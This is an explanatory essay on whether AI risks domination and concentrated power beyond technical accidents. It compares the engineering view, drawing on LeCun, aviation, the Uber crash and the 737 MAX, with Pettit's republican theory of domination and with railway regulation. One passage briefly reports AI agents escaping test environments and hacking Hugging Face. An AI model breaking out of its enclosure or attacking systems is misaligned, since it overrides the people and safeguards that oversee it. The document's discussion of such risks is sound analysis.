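# Can AI pose risks of domination and concentrated power, beyond technical accidents?

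## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Almost everyone agrees that these machines can cause harm, but people disagree about how they cause it and therefore about who has to address it. What might be called the engineering view holds that AI endangers society by failing, as aircraft and trains do, and that engineers and regulators already know how to deal with failure. The power view holds that AI can also endanger society while working exactly as its owners wish, because it may give a few people, a state or the machines themselves power that nobody else can check.

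### AI systems, agents and alignment

The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and plans in response to a request. Their behaviour comes from training rather than a list of written rules. Training adjusts the model's many internal values, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. Further training pushes it towards answers that human or automated judges prefer. The same system can then draft a contract or repair software, though its makers designed it for neither job.

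An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. It can search the web, run a program or send a message, then check the result and choose its next step, often for long stretches without a person approving each action. Organisations used far more agents in 2025 than before and gave them more autonomy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and the growth continued into 2026.

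This is why many people expect AI to take over work that only humans could do. Unlike a machine built for one task, a general system that plans and uses tools has no obvious limit on the tasks it could take over. Once it can do a job, its owner can run many copies of it. How soon this will happen is uncertain. In February 2026, an international scientific review concluded that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with little oversight but could not yet do the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Agents have become more capable since then.

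Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to. Training shapes a model's behaviour only indirectly, so a model may learn to pursue something else. Much of the argument depends on the separate question of whose goals the system pursues, since a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is well aligned.

### Two views of the danger

The engineering view is based on a long record of success. After a failure, investigators use the evidence to find the cause, engineers correct it, and regulators make the correction compulsory, so failures become rarer. Airliners became safe through decades of such work, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. Supporters of this view respond to worries about power by saying that people have abused useful technologies before, and that societies have courts, elections and competition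 law to restrain them, whatever the tool. They see the AI specialist's job as making the machine reliable, while who may use it, and for what, remains a political question.

Common definitions of AI safety fit this view well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early agenda, addressed "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) still defined safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the strict version the "Engineering Conception". On this conception, research counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, which are to identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and reduce the total risk. They think this is too narrow and would count any research that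 aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on the private concentration of power, which the field often treats as marginal. But they concede that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

The power view starts from that misfit. Suppose a government runs a network of cameras whose software never mistakes one face for another. The network would pass every engineering test, because engineers test a system against what its owner asked for, and the people being watched had no say in that. Their safety still depends on what the government later decides to do with the network and whether anyone could stop it. Each gain in accuracy makes a dissident less safe, because errors leave gaps to hide in. Political philosophers call this condition domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices, without being able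 to control that power, even if it is never used.

None of this shows that AI will lead to domination. The same cameras are less dangerous under a strong court than under none, so a defender of the engineering view can fairly say that the court is what matters. The disagreement is about whether AI puts so much power into so few hands that existing courts, elections and competition law can no longer constrain it. If they still can, reliable machines and ordinary politics are enough. Otherwise, making the machines more reliable leaves the problem unsolved or makes it worse.

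### Accidents, misuse and structure

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers and users did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse risk is harm from a person deliberately using AI for a wrongful end, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Researchers try to prevent accidents by making systems more robust and easier to interpret, while governments and laboratories try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous tools from people who would abuse them.

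Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes incentives and the balance of power, even if nothing fails and nobody abuses it. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as their engineers intended, so better signalling or brakes would not have solved the problem. Historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered.

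They also gave a modern example, nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let one country track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could lead to a war in which no AI system fired a weapon. Their economic examples were that AI may favour large companies and so produce monopolies, may make it attractive to replace workers with machines, and may make personal data easier to collect and sell.

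A rough test for whether a danger is structural is to ask what would happen if somebody better replaced the careless engineer or malicious user. If the danger would mostly go away, it came from that person, but if it would stay about the same because anyone in that position would face the same pressures, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

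### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example shows the reverse, where the structure around a machine affects how it behaves. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned emergency braking off because they feared an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. People in the self-driving unit also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who might close it.

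The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry nine months after they wrote. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms part of this account and corrects the rest. The car's system reported no sensor fault, and radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held off braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles an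 hour.

The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber's set-up switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The factory brake avoided her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo said the brake was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit could not rank conflicting commands.

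The evidence that pressure inside the firm led engineers to turn off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard is only suggestive. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018, reported that managers were preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive and that a document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end show. Two days after the document circulated, engineers announced the change by email. They said it was for safety, since a sudden manoeuvre might itself cause a crash. Some employees suspected that the wish for a smooth ride played a part.

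The case for a structural reading doesn't depend on that motive, though. The NTSB named the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and records showed a television programme streaming on her account throughout the trip. But another driver would have worked under the same conditions. Months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had no safety division and had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. The investigators described prolonged inattention as a typical effect of supervising a machine that mostly drives itself. Arizona placed almost no requirements on companies testing such cars with a person on board. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for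 self-driving fatality* (2019) reported.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo brake could stay on, dropped the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car and set up a safety department. This gives the engineering view some support, because investigators traced the long chain of causes and ordinary safety work dealt with much of it. The crash is good evidence that accidents have causes well beyond the machine itself, but it isn't evidence about domination, because it gave nobody power over anybody else.

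### Where domination fits

AI can lead to domination in several ways. A president who uses AI to track opponents, or to replace officials who would refuse an unlawful order, is misusing it. The risk is structural if AI favours large companies so heavily that everyone else comes to depend on a handful of them, which might happen without any wrongdoing. AI systems might also gain power over people against their makers' wishes, which would be an accident by the definitions above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose chapters follow much the same division, places "loss of control" under malfunctions, next to reliability. Its chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, and no chapter in the report is devoted to concentrated power.

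The routes matter because solving alignment would block only one of them. It would stop AI systems from pursuing power that nobody meant them to have, but it wouldn't stop a president from using an obedient system to gain power, and might help by making the system obedient. People who worry mainly about misaligned machines accept this in principle but disagree about how large the risk is. In the discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), Rob Bensinger rated the risk of global totalitarianism after alignment is solved as small but not negligible, and thought it more likely that overconfident developers would do lasting damage short of that.

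Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote the post to argue against sorting AI risks into "accident" and "misuse". "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone meant harm. Krueger thinks neither word describes the most likely disaster, in which people know the risk but accept it because the personal benefit is large. Several readers objected that engineers often speak of accidents without excusing anyone, and that it matters whether an AI system does what its designers wanted. One of them, Steven Byrnes, still gave an example that fits neither word, in which two countries at war each tell their AI to win, both systems obey, and the crossfire kills everyone.

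One event can also belong under several headings. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and says it makes little sense to ask what share of the total is "structural". That seems right, and it is more useful to ask whether each of the three terms applies to a danger than to assign the danger to only one.

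It matters whether a harm comes from an accident, deliberate misuse or competition, because each calls for a different remedy. Better testing helps when a system does something its makers did not intend. When an official's system does exactly what the official intends, testing does not help, and the remedy has to be a law and somebody with the power to enforce it. When each company or government is only keeping up with its rivals, punishing one changes little because the others face the same pressure, so they would have to agree on limits together.

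## Does the comparison with aviation and rail hold?

The best-known defender of the engineering view is LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He has compared AI with the jet engine since at least June 2023, when he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then because nobody had built a turbojet, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

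LeCun gave TIME a fuller version of the comparison. A superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in almost every intellectual task. He said that fearing it would escape control as soon as someone switched it on is like imagining that a company in 1960 built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand passengers on board. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, he added, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He proposes building fixed objectives into an AI system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks them, and he compared choosing those objectives to writing laws for people.

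In Geneva in July 2025, LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to harm people as the next jetliner was to blow up, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is among the world's most regulated industries, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs careful testing and government approval, and that chatbots had no such rules because the risk of major harm from them was small. He conceded that designing AI systems' objectives was "not a solved problem".

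His answer on regulation is weaker than it sounds. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market because their makers show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a clinical trial. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. His estimate also describes the AI he expects, since the safe design he has in mind does not exist yet. TIME's editors pointed out in a note to his interview that aviation reached its present safety after a long process of trial and error that killed thousands of passengers.

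LeCun still compares AI with aviation. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to a Korean-language report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He takes the same view of recent incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called them "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed enclosures.

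But LeCun also believes that AI can be dangerous when it works as intended. In his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he warned that if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply the systems through which people get all their information, the result will be very dangerous for democracy. In Geneva he had called this the biggest danger of AI, at least in the short term. In November 2026 he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of open models to "stay in control", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). His turbojet argument, which the keynote doesn't mention, concerns machines that escape control. Anyone who uses it to dismiss worries about concentrated power is applying it more broadly than he does.

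### How flying became safe

The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). For 2025, IATA (2026) recorded 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common standards for air travel, counts accidents differently. In *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, it reported 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 the year before, and four fatal accidents, down from ten. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributed 260 of the 387 to one Air India crash at Ahmedabad.

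Before an airline can fly a new model, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. American rules for large airliners require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Any combination of failures that could cause one must be extremely improbable, which the FAA takes to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Manufacturers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they have to make their case by analysing how each part might fail and what would follow.

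Redundancy makes such figures attainable. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. But independence is hard to achieve. In 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. A developer who uses several copies of one AI model to check each other's work has a similar problem, because the copies share the same flaws.

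Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole purpose of investigating a crash is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. LeCun's own example shows what this can achieve. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air within three months. Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and government engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate repeated flights until the metal tore. They found metal fatigue, which designers of later jets allowed for.

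Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

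These practices work only where people carry them out. Airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, although differences in aircraft and airports may explain part of the gap. Africa had the highest regional rate, at 7.86. According to Travel Extra's *‘One in eight million chance’*, many accident records there lack the information needed to classify the accident. IATA took this as a sign that states are neglecting their duty to investigate.

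### What the method takes for granted

The method depends on conditions that aviation reliably meets but some uses of AI meet much less well. In aviation, nobody wants a crash, everyone can see when one happens, and investigators can usually trace the cause. The manufacturer, the airline and the insurer all lose money, and ministers and executives fly on the same aircraft as everyone else. Even after a terrible crash, the rest of society can still ground the fleet and correct the fault.

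| Assumption | Aircraft crash | Faulty AI medical tool | Surveillance system that works perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends the harm | True | True | False: the government wants to watch people |
| People can see the harm and trace its cause | Usually, from wreckage and flight recorders | With effort, from statistics | Rarely: people who stay silent leave no evidence |
| Nobody powerful gains from the harm | Mostly true | Mostly true, though the seller may gain by hiding the fault | False: the government gains |
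| Society survives the failure and can learn from it | True | True | Uncertain: those who would demand a change are under watch |

The medical tool nearly fits the comparison. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan used their own hospital's records to check a widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Somebody had to look for this fault, because a patient who dies of sepsis without a warning looks much like any other patient who dies of it. But once the researchers had found the fault, the hospitals, the patients and the company that sold the program all had reason to want a better program, and the company later overhauled it.

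The surveillance system already passes every engineering test, and aviation's other safety practices would only help the government that owns it. Redundancy would keep the network running after protesters smashed some of the cameras, and confidential reports from operators would reveal which streets the cameras missed.

A defender of the comparison can reply that nobody expects aircraft inspectors to decide whom an air force may bomb. Aviation has also seen terrible harm from aircraft with no mechanical fault, as when hijackers flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001. Governments responded with stronger cockpit doors and stricter passenger screening. On this view, power and abuse are a job for other institutions, which is a reasonable division of labour if those institutions can do it.

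The assumption that society survives each failure matters even for accidents. Engineers could learn from the Comet crashes because each killed dozens of people but left everyone else able to withdraw the plane. If an early failure of a very capable AI system left no one able to shut it down, engineers would have no chance to build a safer one. LeCun argues that AI will improve step by step, reaching the level of a rat or a cat before that of a human, which leaves time to make it safe. He separately denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. If he is right about the pace, there would be time to learn from failures as aviation did, but we can't determine whether he is right from the history of jet engines.

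### Railway power and railway injuries

Railways are a better test of whether other institutions can deal with power, because they threatened people's livelihoods as well as their safety. By the 1870s, farmers in the American Midwest could reach distant buyers only through the railways and the grain warehouses beside them. Nine firms controlled Chicago's 14 large warehouses and agreed on prices. Illinois capped storage charges in 1871, and the firm Munn & Scott challenged the law up to the Supreme Court.

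In Munn v. Illinois (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld the state's cap on grain warehouse charges by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that property. He wrote that the warehouses stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from all who passed. Justice Stephen Field objected that this left all property at the mercy of a majority of the legislature. In companion cases, the court also let states cap railway rates. The farmers' complaint was that they had to pay whatever the owners asked, not that there had been accidents.

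Towns had a similar complaint. A town with one railway line often paid more to send goods a short distance than a city with competing lines paid to send them farther over the same track. Large customers also got secret rebates. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on interstate journeys, so Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. The Act required railways to charge reasonable rates and publish them, banned rebates and restricted the higher charges for shorter journeys. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules.

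Congress dealt with injuries in a different law. To join two freight cars, workers had to stand between them and guide an iron link into place as the cars met, and many lost fingers, hands or their lives. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in 1889 that railway workers faced as much danger as soldiers in wartime. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and power brakes, and coupling accidents fell steeply as the railways installed this equipment. The same commission came to enforce both laws, but the safety law did not address freight rates that farmers could not afford.

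The law on power was also harder to make effective. Railways won delays on the couplers until 1900, but a coupler kept working once fitted, while a limit on rates had to be defended every year. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no authority to set rates, and Congress did not grant that authority until 1906. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, had advised a railway president in 1892 not to seek the commission's abolition. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal.

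### Timetables and the First World War

Railways may also have helped cause the First World War, the example Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to explain structural risk. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued this in *War by Timetable* (1969). Each great power planned to move its army by rail in a fixed order. A country that stopped halfway would have its troops scattered along the lines, and one that started late might face an enemy already in position. In July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals warned that this would disrupt a general mobilisation if Germany joined in, and he gave way. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II asked to send the whole German army east and spare France. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a move.

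Others doubt that the railway timetables left leaders so little choice. Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on the German army's railway planning, later published a book to show that the army could have turned east. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the leaders of 1914 chose general mobilisation knowing that it meant war. On that reading, the timetables shortened the time for diplomacy, but leaders still made the decision. This weaker claim is enough for the argument about AI, because having less time for diplomacy is dangerous in itself.

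The war also shows the limits of the remedies that worked on freight rates. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on everyone within a country at once, but no such authority exists above states. Illinois could therefore cap a warehouse's charges, while nobody in 1914 could order the armies of Europe to slow their trains.

### Who checks the manufacturer?

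Even ordinary air safety depends on someone who can overrule the aircraft's manufacturer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing had not classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The FAA had also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

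The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who replied reported undue pressure, according to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The company stood to gain from decisions that made a crash more likely, even though nobody there wanted one.

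After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020 with software that compares both sensors, and that year Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

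Investigators found the fault in the MAX and Boeing had to correct it, which a defender of aviation can fairly count as a success. But the correction came after the second crash, and the first regulators to ground the aircraft did not depend on Boeing. LeCun's claim in Seoul was conditional on AI having proper safety standards. The MAX flew under some of the strictest standards in any industry, and they failed because Boeing had too much say in how to apply them.

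### Which parts of the comparison survive

For faults in AI systems, the comparison largely holds. Independent testing, honest investigation and the reporting of near misses should make AI more reliable, as they did aircraft, as long as failures stay small enough to learn from. But engineering talent alone didn't make flying safe, so anyone who wants AI to follow aviation's path should also want regulators who can halt the use of a product against its maker's wishes, which is more than defenders of the comparison usually demand.

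Even if engineers can make AI reliable, it could still give someone unchecked power. Better engineering would not have lowered the Chicago warehouses' charges. People who hold the engineering view can still take comfort from how that dispute ended, because ordinary law did restrain the owners of a powerful technology, even if it took decades. This was possible because the farmers had votes and the railways could not govern without the legislatures those farmers elected. In the Munn case, Waite wrote that people who feared abuse by a legislature should turn to the polls rather than the courts, but that remedy depends on the voters' power to remove the people who rule them.

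## What are domination and concentrated power?

The farmers could use their votes against the railways because legislators had to face them again at the next election. Political philosophers have long asked about people who have no such way to check those with power over them, including people whom the powerful treat well. The most influential modern answer comes from Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton. It belongs to republicanism, a school of thought named after the Roman republic and unrelated to the US Republican Party.

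### The kind master

A slave may have a kind master who lets her work, marry and travel as she likes and has never stopped her. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, as Isaiah Berlin held, she is free. Philip Pettit thinks she is not, because she does all of this with her master's permission, which he could withdraw at any time. Even though he is kind, she has good reason to keep him in a good mood and to hide opinions he might dislike. Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors, and in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

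A person is dominated when another agent can interfere with choices otherwise open to that person, and the person does not control how the agent uses this power. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), the latest statement of the theory, defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent must know that it has this power, but the person under it need not. For example, a tenant who discovers years later that her landlord could have evicted her at any moment was less free than she thought.

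The condition about control matters most. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) explains that you control another's power if they can use it only on terms that you impose. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. If she refuses you a drink that evening, she interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because she is following your instructions. A master's power is still uncontrolled if he privately resolves to behave well, because he can drop the resolution whenever he likes. Pettit used to call uncontrolled power "arbitrary", which some readers took to mean unjustified, but a master can use his power for excellent reasons and still answer to nobody.

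Pettit is mainly concerned with power over what he calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. In his view, people's basic liberties are protected well enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A state needs a different test, because it interferes with everyone through laws and taxes, and no citizen can control it alone. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share control equally, through elections, courts and protest. If the government then decides to build a prison near your home, you should have reason to blame tough luck rather than officials' ill will.

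### A benefits system that makes no mistakes

Suppose a country uses AI to pay disability benefits, and the software applies the rules correctly in every case. One official sets the rules and can change them at any time, without notice, a vote or an appeal. The official is conscientious and has not changed a rule in years.

The official has the capacity to interfere with a claimant who pays her rent from this benefit, because a new rule could stop her money or deny it to anyone who had joined a protest. The protest rule would affect a basic liberty, since she would have to choose between protesting and keeping her home. She has no control over this because she can't remove the official or appeal, and she might learn of the rule only when her rent went unpaid. The official knows all this and therefore dominates her, even though there has been no accident and she has suffered no harm.

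As with the cameras that never mistake a face, engineering tests would not reveal the problem. Suppose that only the legislature could change the rules, that it had to publish them in advance, and that claimants could appeal to an independent court. These legal changes would remove most of the domination, even if the code and the payments stayed exactly the same, because claimants would share control over the power they live under.

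Domination also comes in degrees. In Pettit's formula, it depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful agent to interfere. An official whom a minister could sack or a newspaper could expose has less power over claimants than one who risks nothing. Most real welfare systems have some such checks, so it is more useful to ask how strong they are than whether they exist.

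### Power exercised through machines

In this example, the official holds the power and exercises it through the software. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by shaping what they may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. He measures such power by its degree (how much it can do to someone), its scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people it covers). A lender that can remotely disable a borrower's car after a missed payment has a greater degree of power than one that must send debt collectors. The head of a company whose software predicts reoffending can influence bail decisions in many American courts at once by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

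Lazar argues that good ends are not enough to justify this power. The people who use it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace infections. Apple and Google, which controlled the phones' software, chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that elected governments' health authorities should have made the decision. He doesn't want to abolish such power. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) holds that people can exercise it properly if they meet all three standards.

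*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) makes the broader claim that every citizen of a digital society is subject to domination, because their basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account under ineffective regulation. This seems too quick. People can depend on a system without being at the mercy of someone who can use it against them at will, and regulation is much weaker in some places than in others. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, has a version of the argument that fits Pettit's conditions better. It argues that developers of AI used in sectors such as healthcare dominate the people subject to their systems, partly because the developers make the decisions.

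*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the idea to advertising and social media. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and it is hard to see how the man has lost a basic liberty. Hamilton's political examples are stronger. When Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, the company had to decide whether to leave the material up, and the victims had no say.

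Hamilton argues that being able to leave a platform doesn't fully protect people from its power, because leaving has become very hard and those who leave must still live under politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect. He accepts that newspapers and television have a similar power. He notes that recent research has eased some fears about how far social media algorithms radicalise people, but he thinks the power to influence people is objectionable even if companies don't use it.

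### Can automation reduce domination?

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) presents the opposite case. Somebody has to decide what a law means in each case, and that person gains power over the people whose cases they decide. Police officers, for example, may search people on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague and courts often defer to the officer, so whether you are searched may depend on one person's judgment of you.

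Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. It treats the same facts in the same way each time, which helps people plan their lives, and nobody gains by flattering it. A claimant who used to depend on a caseworker's mood would be freer if software applied published rules instead.

Sparks and Jayaram also consider the objection that the software may simply carry out the will of whoever installed it. Their example is a bank that automates its loan decisions. Customers have no influence over the bank's managers and can't contest a refusal, so the program would enforce the bankers' interests. They conclude that automation reduces domination when the people's representatives put the system in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and the system considers only factors that everyone can accept as relevant.

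The benefits system fails these conditions. Automation has removed the caseworkers' discretion but left the official's intact and made it more effective, because a new rule reaches every claimant at once and no caseworker can refuse to apply it. Sparks and Jayaram's fallback argument, taken from the republican philosopher Frank Lovett, is that even rules that serve the powerful are better than their whims, because people at least know where they stand. But claimants don't know where they stand if the rules can change overnight. The argument is sound when the rules are under democratic control, so it depends on who controls them.

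It also assumes that the software follows rules. A language model that judges from a claimant's letter whether she is "unable to work" has to settle a question the rule leaves open, much as a caseworker would. Whoever trains or instructs the model can influence that judgment across all claims.

Sparks and Jayaram are themselves uneasy about a machine sending people to prison, even justly. Blaming a program is pointless, but people can blame a judge, and the judge can feel it. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this mutual vulnerability may be part of what makes a community democratic. In a footnote, they allow that this would be different for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a prospect they considered remote. Such an AI would also undermine their premise that automated systems can't dominate.

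### When is power too concentrated?

Power becomes more concentrated when the ability to decide and enforce outcomes shifts into fewer hands. This often leads to domination, but either can exist without the other. In many countries, a small committee sets interest rates for the whole economy. Its power is highly concentrated, but the law defines its task and it has to explain its decisions in public. Nineteenth-century marriage law spread power among millions of husbands but left each largely unchecked at home. Pettit's example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Nora would depend on her husband Torvald's goodwill however kind he was.

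Spreading power out therefore doesn't end domination by itself. If a thousand local officials replaced the one who sets the benefit rules, and each could change them at will, every claimant would still be dominated by an official. Concentration matters because it often removes checks on power. Rival companies, parties or branches of government can restrain one another, but this becomes harder as their number falls. Each decision by those who still hold power also affects more people.

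*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines the worst case narrowly. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be power over what people believe. A company that earns enormous profits from AI does not meet this definition through wealth alone. A dictator who uses AI to seize a country but falls to a rebellion a year later does not meet it either, because the definition requires lock-in, meaning that the situation has become very hard or impossible to reverse.

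Stead and Hobbs also hold that concentrated power is harmful only when someone uses it to disempower others. Pettit would object to unchecked power even if it were never used, because a kind ruler who had it over everyone would already dominate them. Stead and Hobbs's narrower definition is useful for deciding which dangers are most urgent, but a society that waited for the ruler to act might no longer be able to stop him.

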